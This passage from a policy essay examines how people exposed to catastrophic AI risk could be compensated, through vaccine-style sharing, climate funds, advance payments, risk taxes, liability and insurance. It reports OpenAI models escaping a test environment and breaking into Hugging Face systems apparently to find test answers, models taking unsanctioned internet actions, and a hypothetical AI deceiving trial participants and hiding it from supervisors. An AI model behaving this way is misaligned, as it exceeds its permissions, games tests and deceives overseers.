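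If these manufacturers made 10 billion doses of a vaccine, the WHO could distribute 2 billion, at least half of them free. It would get them as they were produced, which matters because rich countries bought up much of the early supply of Covid vaccines. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing those vaccines, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion.

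The agreement left the details to an annex, which countries were still negotiating at the end of 2025. No country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. A manufacturer that stays out of the system would owe nothing under it.

Under the exchange, a country has a claim because it contributes something, and Indonesia had leverage because it could stop contributing. Countries without AI developers also have some leverage, through their customers, data in their own languages, and officials who can help or hinder chip export controls. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept a set of security principles to access markets. A large group of countries could insist on that more easily than Barbados alone. But the farmer can't withhold anything, and if claims depend on contribution, people in the countries with the least to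 offer get the least.

The vaccine system is also a better model because it provides help during the disaster, when a share of AI profits would be worth little. Developers could instead promise to reserve part of their computing power, and their best tools for repairing software or designing vaccines, for countries without their own. The experience of COVAX suggests that they would have to agree on the share before the emergency.

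### Paying for climate damage without admitting fault

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI, because the people in danger contribute almost nothing to the cause. In 1991, small island states first proposed an international scheme to pay for damage from rising seas. In November 2022, governments agreed to create a fund for "loss and damage", meaning harm that countries have failed to prevent or adapt to.

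Rich countries insisted that the money would not be compensation. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they also decided that its article on loss and damage gives no basis for "any liability or compensation", and they kept that position when they set up the fund. Contributions are voluntary. Germany and the United Arab Emirates each pledged 100 million dollars. The United States, which has emitted far more carbon dioxide than either, pledged 17.5 million.

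By late 2025 governments had pledged a little under 800 million dollars to the international climate loss and damage fund and paid in roughly half. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino have estimated that developing countries' climate losses will reach 290 to 580 billion dollars a year by 2030. At the lower figure, the pledges would cover about one day of losses. The fund invited its first applications in November 2025, for 250 million dollars in grants. At least half of that is for the least developed countries and small islands.

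This fund links payment to damage without requiring a country to prove who caused it. That would be useful after an AI disaster if nobody could tell which model the attackers had used. But no country has a right to a particular sum, and governments that emit more don't have to pay more. The proposed UN fund for AI would also depend on donations, and it would be even less connected to harm, since countries would qualify by lacking the means to use AI, not by being exposed to its dangers.

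### Suing across a border

Countries that suffer harm could instead turn to the courts. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that had damaged land in Washington State, ruling that no state may let its territory be a source of serious damage of that kind to another. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that fails to do so may owe reparation if the causal link to the damage is clear enough.

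A country that suffered an AI disaster could argue that the developer's government had a similar duty to supervise the company. No court has accepted this argument, and it would be hard to find one that could hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states accept its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has no such acceptance in force.

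Victims could also sue the company itself. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, explains why this is difficult when the company and the victims are in different countries. Suppose a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a model that an American company has released, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The victims can probably sue the local firm, but the American company's legal responsibility is unsettled. To hold the American company liable, they would have to establish which country's courts could hear the case and which country's law applied, and then show how the model had caused the injury.

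Tran looks for solutions in treaties on nuclear accidents. Under the Paris Convention, which covers mainly Western European countries, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable even if it was not careless. Victims bring all their claims against the operator, normally in the country where the accident happened. Compensation comes first from at least 700 million euros of private insurance, then at least 500 million from the state where the plant is, and then at least 300 million from the member states together.

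If an AI disaster cost 200 billion, which is at the low end of what Amodei fears, the total of 1.5 billion euros would pay for less than 1 per cent of the damage. The treaties also protect only people in the countries they cover. Until the late 1980s the Paris Convention and the UN's Vienna Convention operated separately, so an accident in a country that belonged to one did not automatically entitle people in a member country of the other to compensation. China, which has many reactors, belongs to neither. An AI treaty without the United States or China would have the same gap, and it would matter more because they lead AI development.

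Tran also doubts that AI has an equivalent of the plant operator. The business that deploys a model may be a small firm in a poor country that could never pay for a disaster. For catastrophes, it would make more sense to send claims to the company that trained the model, which has more money and more control over what the model can do. This would be harder to justify if other people had downloaded the model and removed its safeguards, although the developer chose to release it in a form that let them.

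Another precedent is the scheme that COVAX set up with the WHO and the UN children's agency, which paid people injured by Covid vaccines without requiring them to sue or prove fault. It covered countries with weak courts and war zones. Tran points out that governments had a good reason to back it, because vaccination protects everybody. Using public money to cover the harms of a commercial product would let companies keep the profits while the public covered the losses. That objection applies to a scheme for AI victims financed by taxpayers, but not to one financed by developers.

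### Would wider access make AI more dangerous?

Sharing AI could increase the danger that gives these countries their claim. Dennis and colleagues warn that more people would be able to misuse powerful systems, and that new developers would add to the pressure to release products quickly. Once a company has published a model for download, nobody can recall it.

This is a good reason not to give everyone the most capable models, but a much weaker reason not to share money. Recipients could spend the money on computing power, but the sums under discussion would not buy much. If the UN's 3 billion dollars went equally to the 92 countries it classes as vulnerable, each would get about 33 million dollars. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that training a single leading model could cost 1 billion dollars by 2027.

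Many useful systems are not very dangerous. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports a UN scientific panel's finding that AI applications for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and farming. The panel also found that users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Paying native speakers to test models in those languages would therefore make them safer and more useful.

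Leading countries could reduce the pressure to race each other by sharing money, as in Tan's proposal to share the prize. Sharing technology could instead increase that pressure, because a country that was too far behind to compete might join the race if the technology brought it close to the leaders.

### Would poorer countries gain more from speed?

Some people think the best thing rich countries can do for poor ones is to develop AI quickly. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and many of them could die if a new medicine or a better crop arrived a year late. If sharing schemes took chips and engineers away from the leading companies, they might cause such delays and hurt the people they were meant to help. Dennis and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They also note that AI has spread quite widely by itself, as prices have fallen and people in more than 150 countries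 have downloaded free models.

Jones's formula supports this argument only if the growth reaches poorer people. If a new medicine takes 20 years to get from a rich city to the farmer's village, developing it a year sooner brings it to the farmer a year sooner. Building clinics that cut the wait to 15 years would bring it five years sooner. Funding clinics would take hardly any chips or engineers from AI companies.

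Developing AI quickly may also hurt some poor countries. Many of them depend on industries that need a lot of cheap labour, and if AI and robots could do that work for less, companies would have less reason to keep factories and call centres there. A country could then lose its main source of income while also facing the risk of a catastrophe.

People in poorer countries may reasonably disagree about how fast AI should advance, as people in rich countries do, but at present others mostly decide for them. Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). He asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with common tests and independent oversight of advanced models. Of the countries at the UN's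 first worldwide talks on governing AI in July 2026, 111 had never taken part in a discussion of the subject.

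## Could people be paid in advance for being exposed?

The people of Barbados would have a clearer claim if, before building a dangerous system, developers had to pay everyone it would endanger. In 2023 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit in California, proposed such a payment and called it "apocalypse insurance".

Ordinary liability insurance relies on pooling. Suppose a hundred companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing ten times as much damage as they could pay for. If each puts a tenth of its wealth into a common fund, the fund will have enough to cover one accident, which is the expected number. Pooling doesn't work for human extinction, because the victims, the insurer and the courts would all be gone. An insurer could charge a developer almost nothing for cover against causing extinction, since nobody would ever make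 a claim. A law that forced developers to buy this cover would give them no reason to be careful.

Soares therefore wants developers to pay each exposed person directly, in advance, for risking their life. Aircraft, for example, slightly endanger the people they fly over, and a strict libertarian might say that those people should charge the airline a tiny sum. If the airline gains enough from the route, it can pay them and still profit, so everyone is better off. Soares argues that keeping the gains from a gamble while leaving others to cover the losses is in effect stealing, so even someone who dislikes regulation should want developers to pay.

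He doesn't claim to have a workable scheme, and he leaves open how to measure the risk, whether developers could pay with a share of future gains, and whether people born later should count. He also doubts that the world has the institutions to run one. In practice he favours an internationally coordinated shutdown of AI development, enforced by governments, though he doesn't expect that to work either.

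One critic objected that a payment due whether or not anything goes wrong isn't insurance but something more like a purchase. The difference matters in a disaster that some people survive, because the injured would have only the money they had received beforehand, which raises the callousness objection again.

### What would it cost?

The simplest payment would be a person's chance of death multiplied by the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, a 0.1 per cent risk would mean paying each person $10,000, or $80 trillion for eight billion people. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates.

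| Chance that everyone dies | Payment per person | Total | Compared with world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 34,000 | $294 | $2.35 trillion | 1 week |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $80 trillion | 7.6 months |
| 1% | $100,000 | $800 trillion | 6.3 years |
| 10% | $1 million | $8,000 trillion | 63 years |

The first row shows the risk that the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI could pay for by handing over every share.

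The US Department of Transportation now values a life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. At that value, paying everyone in the world for a 0.1 per cent risk of death would cost $114 trillion. The cost would keep rising if AI made people richer.

These payments would move money from some people to others, so humanity as a whole wouldn't be poorer. But developers would first have to own or borrow the $80 trillion, and no lender has that much to lend.

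### The same death at different prices

The $10 million figure reflects how much Americans pay for safety out of American incomes. People in poorer countries have less to spend, so economists often use a lower value there, though they disagree about how steeply it should fall. The next table simply scales the value in proportion to income per person, calculated from the shares of world output and population in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The sums are in American purchasing power.

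| Place | Value of a life | Payment for a 0.1% risk | Payment for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 million | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Euro area | $7.5 million | $7,500 | $75,000 |
| China | $3.3 million | $3,300 | $33,000 |
| World average | $2.9 million | $2,900 | $29,000 |
| India | $1.3 million | $1,300 | $13,000 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $710,000 | $710 | $7,100 |

Scaling cuts the total for a 0.1 per cent risk from $80 trillion to about $24 trillion, or 11 per cent of world output measured by purchasing power. For a 1 per cent risk, the total is still more than the world produces in a year.

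The payments are lower because $710 is worth about as much to someone with a fourteenth of the average American's income as $10,000 is to the average American. If the aim is to pay each person just enough to make them willing to take the risk, the scaled payments may be roughly right.

But the American and the African would both lose their lives, and the same developer would have endangered them both. The African's price is lower only because the African is poor, which is the problem Hayenhjelm saw in justifying a wrong by improving a poor person's life. Scaled prices would also encourage developers to move risks to poorer places. Suppose a test had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing ten million people nearby. The developer would owe $100 billion for running it in the United States and about $7 billion for running it in sub-Saharan Africa. DOT doesn't scale its values by income among Americans,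 so a safer road counts for as much in a poor town as in a rich one.

Paying everyone the world average of $2,900 would cost the same $24 trillion. An African would get four times the scaled payment, but an American would get less than a third of what the American figures imply. Paying everyone the same amount without underpaying anyone would require the American rate, which would cost another $56 trillion.

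### Why the price fails for large risks

Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the value of a statistical life is based on choices, such as buying a bike helmet or taking a dangerous job for extra pay, that often change a person's risk of death by only about 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, but none of them has agreed to die for that amount.

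Shulman and Thornley use the figure to work out how much the US government should spend on preventing global catastrophes, defined as events that kill at least five billion people. They estimate that a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average and be worth at least $646 billion, even with a low value of life and a heavy discount for delay. Each American's chance of death would fall by about 1 in 1,800, which is not far from the risks the original figure is based on. By contrast, a 10 per cent risk of extinction is a thousand times as large as a 1 in 10,000 risk.

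The price per unit of risk must rise as the risk grows, because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The next table shows how much Jones's average American would need to accept each risk, using the formula described earlier with a risk aversion of 2. This person consumes $40,000 a year, has 40 years left and would otherwise never get richer. The middle column multiplies the risk by Jones's value of a life, about $9.6 million.

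| One-off risk of death | Price if every unit of risk costs the same | Price this person would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9,600 | $9,700 |
| 1% | $96,000 | $103,000 |
| 5% | $480,000 | $740,000 |
| 10% | $960,000 | $3.2 million |
| 14% | $1.3 million | $67 million |
| 15% | $1.4 million | No sum is enough |

The simple method is accurate for risks up to about 1 per cent, but becomes very inaccurate above that. If the person's consumption would have grown by 2 per cent a year over those 40 years anyway, no sum would be enough to compensate for a risk above about 9.8 per cent.

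Richer people reach that point at a lower risk, so the founders of AI companies would be among the hardest people to pay. By the same formula, someone who consumes ten times the average should refuse any risk above 1.4 per cent, whatever the payment. One of Soares's critics said he would accept a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse it at any price if he already had $50 million. If everyone exposed had to agree, one rich person could block the scheme.

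Some people would refuse for other reasons, such as fear for their children. People who care about humanity's survival couldn't buy anything with the money that would make up for human extinction. A government could override refusals by setting the price itself, as it does when it buys land for a road from an unwilling owner. Soares's trade would then be a compulsory purchase, without the mutual agreement that made it attractive to libertarians.

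### Who would set the probability?

The price depends even more on the estimated risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 per cent. At $10 million a life, Hubinger's estimate implies more than $1 million for every person on Earth. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one bettor guesses that the yearly risk of human extinction is 1 in 10 million, which implies a payment of $1 per person per year. Anthropic could pay the $8 billion total from its cash on hand. The other bettor, Colbourn, thinks extinction is about 90 per cent likely if AGI arrives.

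If advance payments depended on the estimated risk, a developer would prefer a low estimate. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests that governments survey experts every year, including those who work for the developers, and pay them for informative answers. The payment rule, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted. People usually treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. So someone who privately believes the risk is 5 per cent will expect others to underestimate how common that answer is, and can expect to earn the most by giving it.

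Companies would still gain from understating the risk if that lowered their fees. Trout suggests setting each company's fee without using its own answers, so that they could affect only its rivals' fees, and recruiting most of the respondents from outside the industry. That could produce honest answers, but nobody could check them against past cases. Because experts disagree so widely, whoever chose the respondents would have a great deal of power over the fees.

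A market might seem more neutral than a panel, but a footnote in *existential risks* remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since nobody could collect the winnings. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, proposed an "apocalypse bet" that avoids this problem. Suppose one person expects the world to end by 2020 and another thinks it will last until 2030. The optimist pays the pessimist an ounce of gold every year until 2020. If the world is still there, the pessimist pays back two ounces a year until 2030. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in these contracts would show when traders expected the end.

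The economist Robin Hanson objected that the market would mostly reveal interest rates, and Yudkowsky later agreed. Money now in exchange for more money later is a loan, and its interest rate depends on how much people want the money sooner and whether they trust the borrower to repay, as well as on how much they fear an apocalypse. Someone who expects to die soon of old age might also take the money without fearing an apocalypse.

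Two real bets show the problem. The economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030 (Caplan, 2017). *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, in which Caplan gave Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500 on the same date, less than four years away. If Colbourn could borrow $250 at 5 per cent above inflation, he would owe about $304 after four years, and he wouldn't have to repay that after an apocalypse either, so the loan would be better for him however likely he thinks extinction is. Accepting the bet shows that he is willing to back his view in public, but a government couldn't work out from it a probability to use in setting a price.

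Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy what they think are their last few years. This is weak evidence about what pessimists believe, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent still has a 90 per cent chance of having to repay the debt.

### Paying with the future

Soares thinks companies should be able to pay partly in shares of the value their technology creates. That would make the scheme more affordable, but shares that pay out only if the technology succeeds can't help anyone after a disaster, and promising them costs a company nothing today. A company that planned to keep 10 per cent of an immense future value could offer to keep 9 per cent instead. On paper, that 1 per cent might cover the whole price, and the company would carry on as before.

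It is also unclear whether developers should be able to borrow against all the value their AI could create, or only the part that wouldn't exist without them, a question Soares raises. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI will be worth $1,000 trillion and that a more careful rival would deliver it two years later. If each year of delay costs 2 per cent of the value, the hasty company adds about $40 trillion. At $10 million a life, that would pay for an extra risk of at most 0.05 per cent.

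A developer that paid in shares would also benefit in two ways from playing down the danger, because a lower estimate reduces the compensation owed and makes the shares look more likely to pay out. Cash paid in advance doesn't have this weakness.

### A tax scaled to risk

A government could instead tax developers according to the danger they create. Even a tax far too small to compensate anyone could change what they do. If a developer had to pay $80 billion for each percentage point of extinction risk, a ten-thousandth of the full price, it would spend up to $80 billion more on a safety measure that cut the risk by one point. Without the tax, the developer in the earlier illustration, which stood to gain $0.5 trillion or lose at most $1 trillion, would pay only $15 billion for the same measure, or 1 per cent of the $1.5 trillion difference between the two outcomes. But if the government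 shared the revenue among everyone on Earth, each person would get $10 for a 1 per cent chance of death.

Trout's proposal is close to such a tax. Developers would pay a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain size, and the survey would determine the amount. The money would go to safety research, not to the people exposed. This could still benefit the farmer, who would be safer without needing a bank account but would have no say in how much risk remained.

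Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government cover because they depended only on a plant's maximum power. Once a plant was built, its operator paid the same however careful it was. A tax based only on the computing power used in training would have the same fault, so the survey would also have to account for each developer's precautions.

Faivre and Cen think taxation has practical advantages. Governments already have auditors and collection systems, and the US Congress can pass many tax measures by a simple majority. But a tax meant to correct behaviour has to match the harm closely, and they consider the probability and cost of a catastrophe inherently speculative. They also discuss taxing the unusually high profits of companies that build very large models, which would be easier to collect, but two companies with the same profits would pay the same tax even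 if their safety records differed. Lower rates for models that pass safety tests would help, unless companies learned to pass the tests without making their models safer.

They also worry that companies would treat paying a tax as moral permission to cause harm, which they say matters in cases like unsafe AI development, where payment can't reverse the harm. They suggest that putting a price on privacy violations and discrimination may be wrong in principle, since it implies that some amount is acceptable if the company pays. If that is true of discrimination, it seems true of a large risk of killing everyone too. A tax makes more sense for the risks that remain after a regulator has forbidden the larger ones.

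### What if nobody can afford the price?

No developer could pay $800 trillion for a 1 per cent risk, but supporters of the price can say that it is meant to stop developers who can't pay. The sum is enormous because a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average. A factory that can't afford to compensate the neighbours it poisons has to clean up or close, however many neighbours it has. If AI's gains made up for the danger, the people who expected to receive them should be willing to finance the payment. Using a lower value of life wouldn't make the payment affordable either, since the income-scaled price of a 1 per cent risk is still more than a year of world output.

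Critics can answer that the price leaves out what people might gain. Suppose an AI system has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise give each person 20 more years of life. Each person would be owed $10,000 for the risk, but the extra years, at $250,000 each, would be worth $5 million to them. Nearly everybody would accept the system without payment, yet the developer would have to abandon it if it had to raise $80 trillion before earning anything.

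The method would also require very large payments outside AI. Anyone whose work had a 1 in 25 million chance of ending the world would owe $3.2 billion, which might close laboratories that most people want to keep open. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within a century and assume that such a war would kill at least five billion people. The countries with nuclear weapons would therefore owe each person about $280,000. They couldn't pay that much, but many people would conclude that having the weapons is wrong rather than that the price is mistaken.

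The critics are right that a fair price should subtract what people gain. Developers would then owe money only to people who lose overall, and only the amount of their net loss. Suppose two billion people gain nothing. For a 0.1 per cent risk, they would be due $20 trillion at the American value of life, which no company could pay. If they were as poor as the average person in sub-Saharan Africa, the scaled price would be $1.4 trillion, which the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI could cover by giving up much of their shares. The scheme would then be affordable only because the people being paid were poor. At a 1 per cent risk, even the scaled price would be ten times as high, more than both companies together could pay. Subtracting AI's benefits would not lower it, because these two billion people don't receive any.

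## Can liability and insurance make developers carry the losses?

If no developer can afford to pay everyone at risk before a disaster, the law could make developers pay afterwards or buy insurance now. Such rules can deter developers from taking risks and compensate the people harmed, but a rule may do only one of these. For example, a fine that goes to the treasury deters a company but doesn't compensate its victims, while a taxpayer-funded relief fund helps victims but gives the company no reason to be careful.

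### What a victim has to prove now

In the United States, a person harmed by an AI system would usually have to sue for negligence, which means proving that the developer skipped a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil says in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that this inquiry is narrow. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have built the model. As long as nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe, a developer could take every standard precaution, still cause a disaster, and owe nothing.

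Product liability law sounds stricter but would probably give a similar result. A victim would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is hard if nobody has such a design. Courts also impose strict liability on "abnormally dangerous" activities, as in Fletcher's rule for one-sided risks. Weil thinks courts could put the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems in this category, but doesn't expect them to do so without a better understanding of the danger.

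In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently looking for the answers to the test. They didn't touch customer data. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it had little leverage. It asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the dispute.

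Even a victim who wins a lawsuit can collect only what the company and its insurers have. Weil puts the largest existing insurance policies at about $10 billion. At $10 million a life, that would cover 1,000 deaths.

### Paying for a disaster that nearly happened

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes three changes. Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they had been. Developers would also have to carry insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities, and could not deploy a model unless they found an insurer or showed they had enough money of their own. Some harms would still be too large for any company or policy to cover, so Weil would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's loss. If a system did limited harm in a way that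 suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would have to pay for the catastrophe it had risked.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. The participants would share that $2 billion as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million as well as the $100,000.

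This award is a tool for deterrence. It pays each participant 200 times their loss and nothing to the other people the system endangered, though a legislature could send the punitive part to a public fund. If the catastrophe happened later, the company could be bankrupt and unable to compensate the victims in full.

The size of the award also has to reflect how likely a near miss is, because before deployment the developer expects to pay only if the system fails in a small way first and somebody sues. The next table shows the total award that would bring the developer's expected payment to the full $2 billion.

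| Chance of a near miss that leads to an award | Award needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion |

Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand before its share sale, could not have paid the last of these.

Liability deters less well when the danger is very large, because a developer can't pay more than it has. If each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion, which Anthropic could barely pay. A one-in-100,000 chance is an expected loss of $800 billion, which would ruin the company, as would the award for a 1 or a 10 per cent chance. Punitive damages would therefore give a developer a strong reason to avoid any near miss, but no further reason to cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

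### Weil's answers to objections

If a dangerous system gave no warning before a catastrophe, there would be no near miss to punish. Weil accepts that liability would then fail and that governments would need other tools. He replies that the scheme needs few cases, since expecting some would be enough to change developers' behaviour. Recent experience supports him. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. However, a more capable system might hide its aims until it could succeed, so frequent small failures today don't guarantee a warning later.

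Developers might also learn to prevent small failures without reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore award the largest damages when the precautions against the small harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

Trout, who proposed the yearly expert survey described earlier, doubts that courts could estimate these risks consistently, and suspects that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research. Weil answers that errors matter little if juries are as likely to guess too high as too low, because developers respond to the award they expect. He adds that regulators need such estimates too, and must make them before anyone has seen how a system fails. Weil's first answer works better when there are many cases than when there are only a few, because a single estimate that is ten times too high may bankrupt a company before errors in its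 favour can offset the loss.

Courts may be the largest obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and judges resist awards that are a high multiple of the victim's loss, such as 200 times. Polinsky and Shavell, of Stanford and Harvard, argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for cases in which ordinary damages deter too little, but courts did not adopt the idea. Weil thinks judges have the power to change the rules but that legislatures are more likely to do it. With a statute, developers would also know what they could be liable for before the first accident.

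Even a working system of liability and insurance would not cover some harms. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a developer whose published research helps rivals catch up, which pushes the leading companies to hurry. Nobody could reasonably sue that developer for the accident that followed. The threat of damages would also do little to restrain a government that built AI itself.

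Robin Hanson earlier suggested "foom liability", named after slang for an AI that rapidly improves itself until it is overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson would also add punitive damages to smaller harms, but by a fixed formula. A court would check for a list of features that could lead to this kind of takeover, such as self-improvement, and multiply the damages for each one present. If each feature doubled the award, a $10 million harm with five of them would cost $320 million.

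Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told Filan that Hanson's formula is fairly arbitrary and gives every feature equal weight, and that juries would still have to use their judgement because many features are matters of degree. Weil's own formula is meant to estimate the expected loss, which is the right quantity, but nobody can yet measure its inputs well. A legislature could reasonably prefer a cruder rule that developers could predict, if liability under it rose steeply enough with the danger.

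### Insurers back away

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. In 2026 more than 60 American insurers applied to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. One insurer's policy wording excludes any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and specialist policies for businesses that use AI cover at most $25 to $50 million. Insurers can absorb many unrelated accidents, but a fault in a single widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once.

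The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about whether AI can be insured are exaggerated, and expect a specialised market to grow, as one did for hacking. The hacking market took about 20 years to mature. If a law now required each developer to hold $10 billion of cover, OpenAI would need more than 30 times the cover it reportedly has. The law might work as a temporary ban, which some of the people exposed would welcome.

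Insurance pays victims more reliably than a lawsuit against a bankrupt company, but it can weaken deterrence, since an insured company has less reason to avoid losses. Insurers can offset this by inspecting their customers and charging careful ones less. According to researchers Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom CSIS cites, cyber insurers mostly failed to do so. They competed on price and coverage, and their payments to ransomware gangs arguably financed more attacks.

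Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful about insurance for rare disasters, where insurers can't rely on past claims and have to study the technology. Trout now works for a company that insures AI, though he finished the research before joining. He reports that by the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly the right order of magnitude, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. He proposes that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, so that each would have a stake in the others' safety.

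Investors could take on some of the risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) adapts the catastrophe bonds that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they eventually get it back. Developers with worse scores on an independent safety index would pay a higher return.

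If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they would provide $50 million a year. The authors guess a 2 per cent expected annual loss and add four to six times that amount for uncertainty, so investors would want 10 to 14 per cent a year. At those rates, $50 million a year would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million to cover losses. The authors call this a floor and think the market could reach $3 to $5 billion within years.

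Even $5 billion would cover only 2.5 per cent of a $200 billion disaster. The bonds would also do little at first to deter developers from taking risks. A developer with $100 million of cover that improved its safety enough to cut the rate it paid from 14 to 10 per cent would save $4 million a year, a trivial sum for a company with tens of billions in revenue. The price would still be informative, because if nobody would buy a bond at a plausible rate, that would suggest investors thought the danger was greater than developers admitted.

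The definition of a disaster would also matter to victims. Relying on a court's judgment would be accurate but slow. Relying on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of computing power, would release the money quickly, but the event may not match the harm people suffer.

### The nuclear bargain

In the 1950s, American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability in return for an assured source of money for victims. Plant owners must accept all liability for damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of cover.

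| Layer | Who pays | Most it would pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant | $500 million |
| Shared industry cover | The owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million for each | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, 5 per cent more | About $0.8 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

The Act has been good at compensating people. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers had money ready for families by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has exceeded the first layer. But after a very large one, the industry's full share would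 take nearly seven years to arrive, because owners need not pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor.

The nuclear liability scheme has a weaker effect on deterrence, because in its shared layer the owner of the reactor that melts down pays the same as the owner of every other reactor. But that owner would also lose its plant, which is a strong reason for care, and each owner has a reason to watch the others. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recounts how the industry's own inspection body helped to bring about the dismissal of a utility's senior executives by warning its board and the regulator.

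Critics object that the cap is a subsidy, because owners don't pay for insurance against the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost the public more than $90 billion. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors on one site would be capped at $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, cites one government estimate of the subsidy at $3.05 billion a year for the whole industry and another at a few hundred thousand dollars a year per reactor, which for about a hundred reactors would be tens of millions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) defends the scheme by noting that the government has made a modest profit from it. This is weak evidence against a subsidy, since anyone who insures against a rare disaster makes a profit until it happens.

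CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme like this for AI. It reports an industry sketch in which private insurance would cover about $500 million, an industry pool would cover losses above that up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover the rest. If the pool held $20 billion, the companies would cover about a tenth of a $200 billion disaster. CSIS warns that a hundred reactors in known places are much easier to insure than a model that thousands of businesses use.

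Trout defends a cap on liability by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect. He says they would be better off than now with compulsory insurance and a cap set well above what a company could pay. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mostly make them scale back their work. That may be the right result for a technology that endangers people who gain nothing from it.

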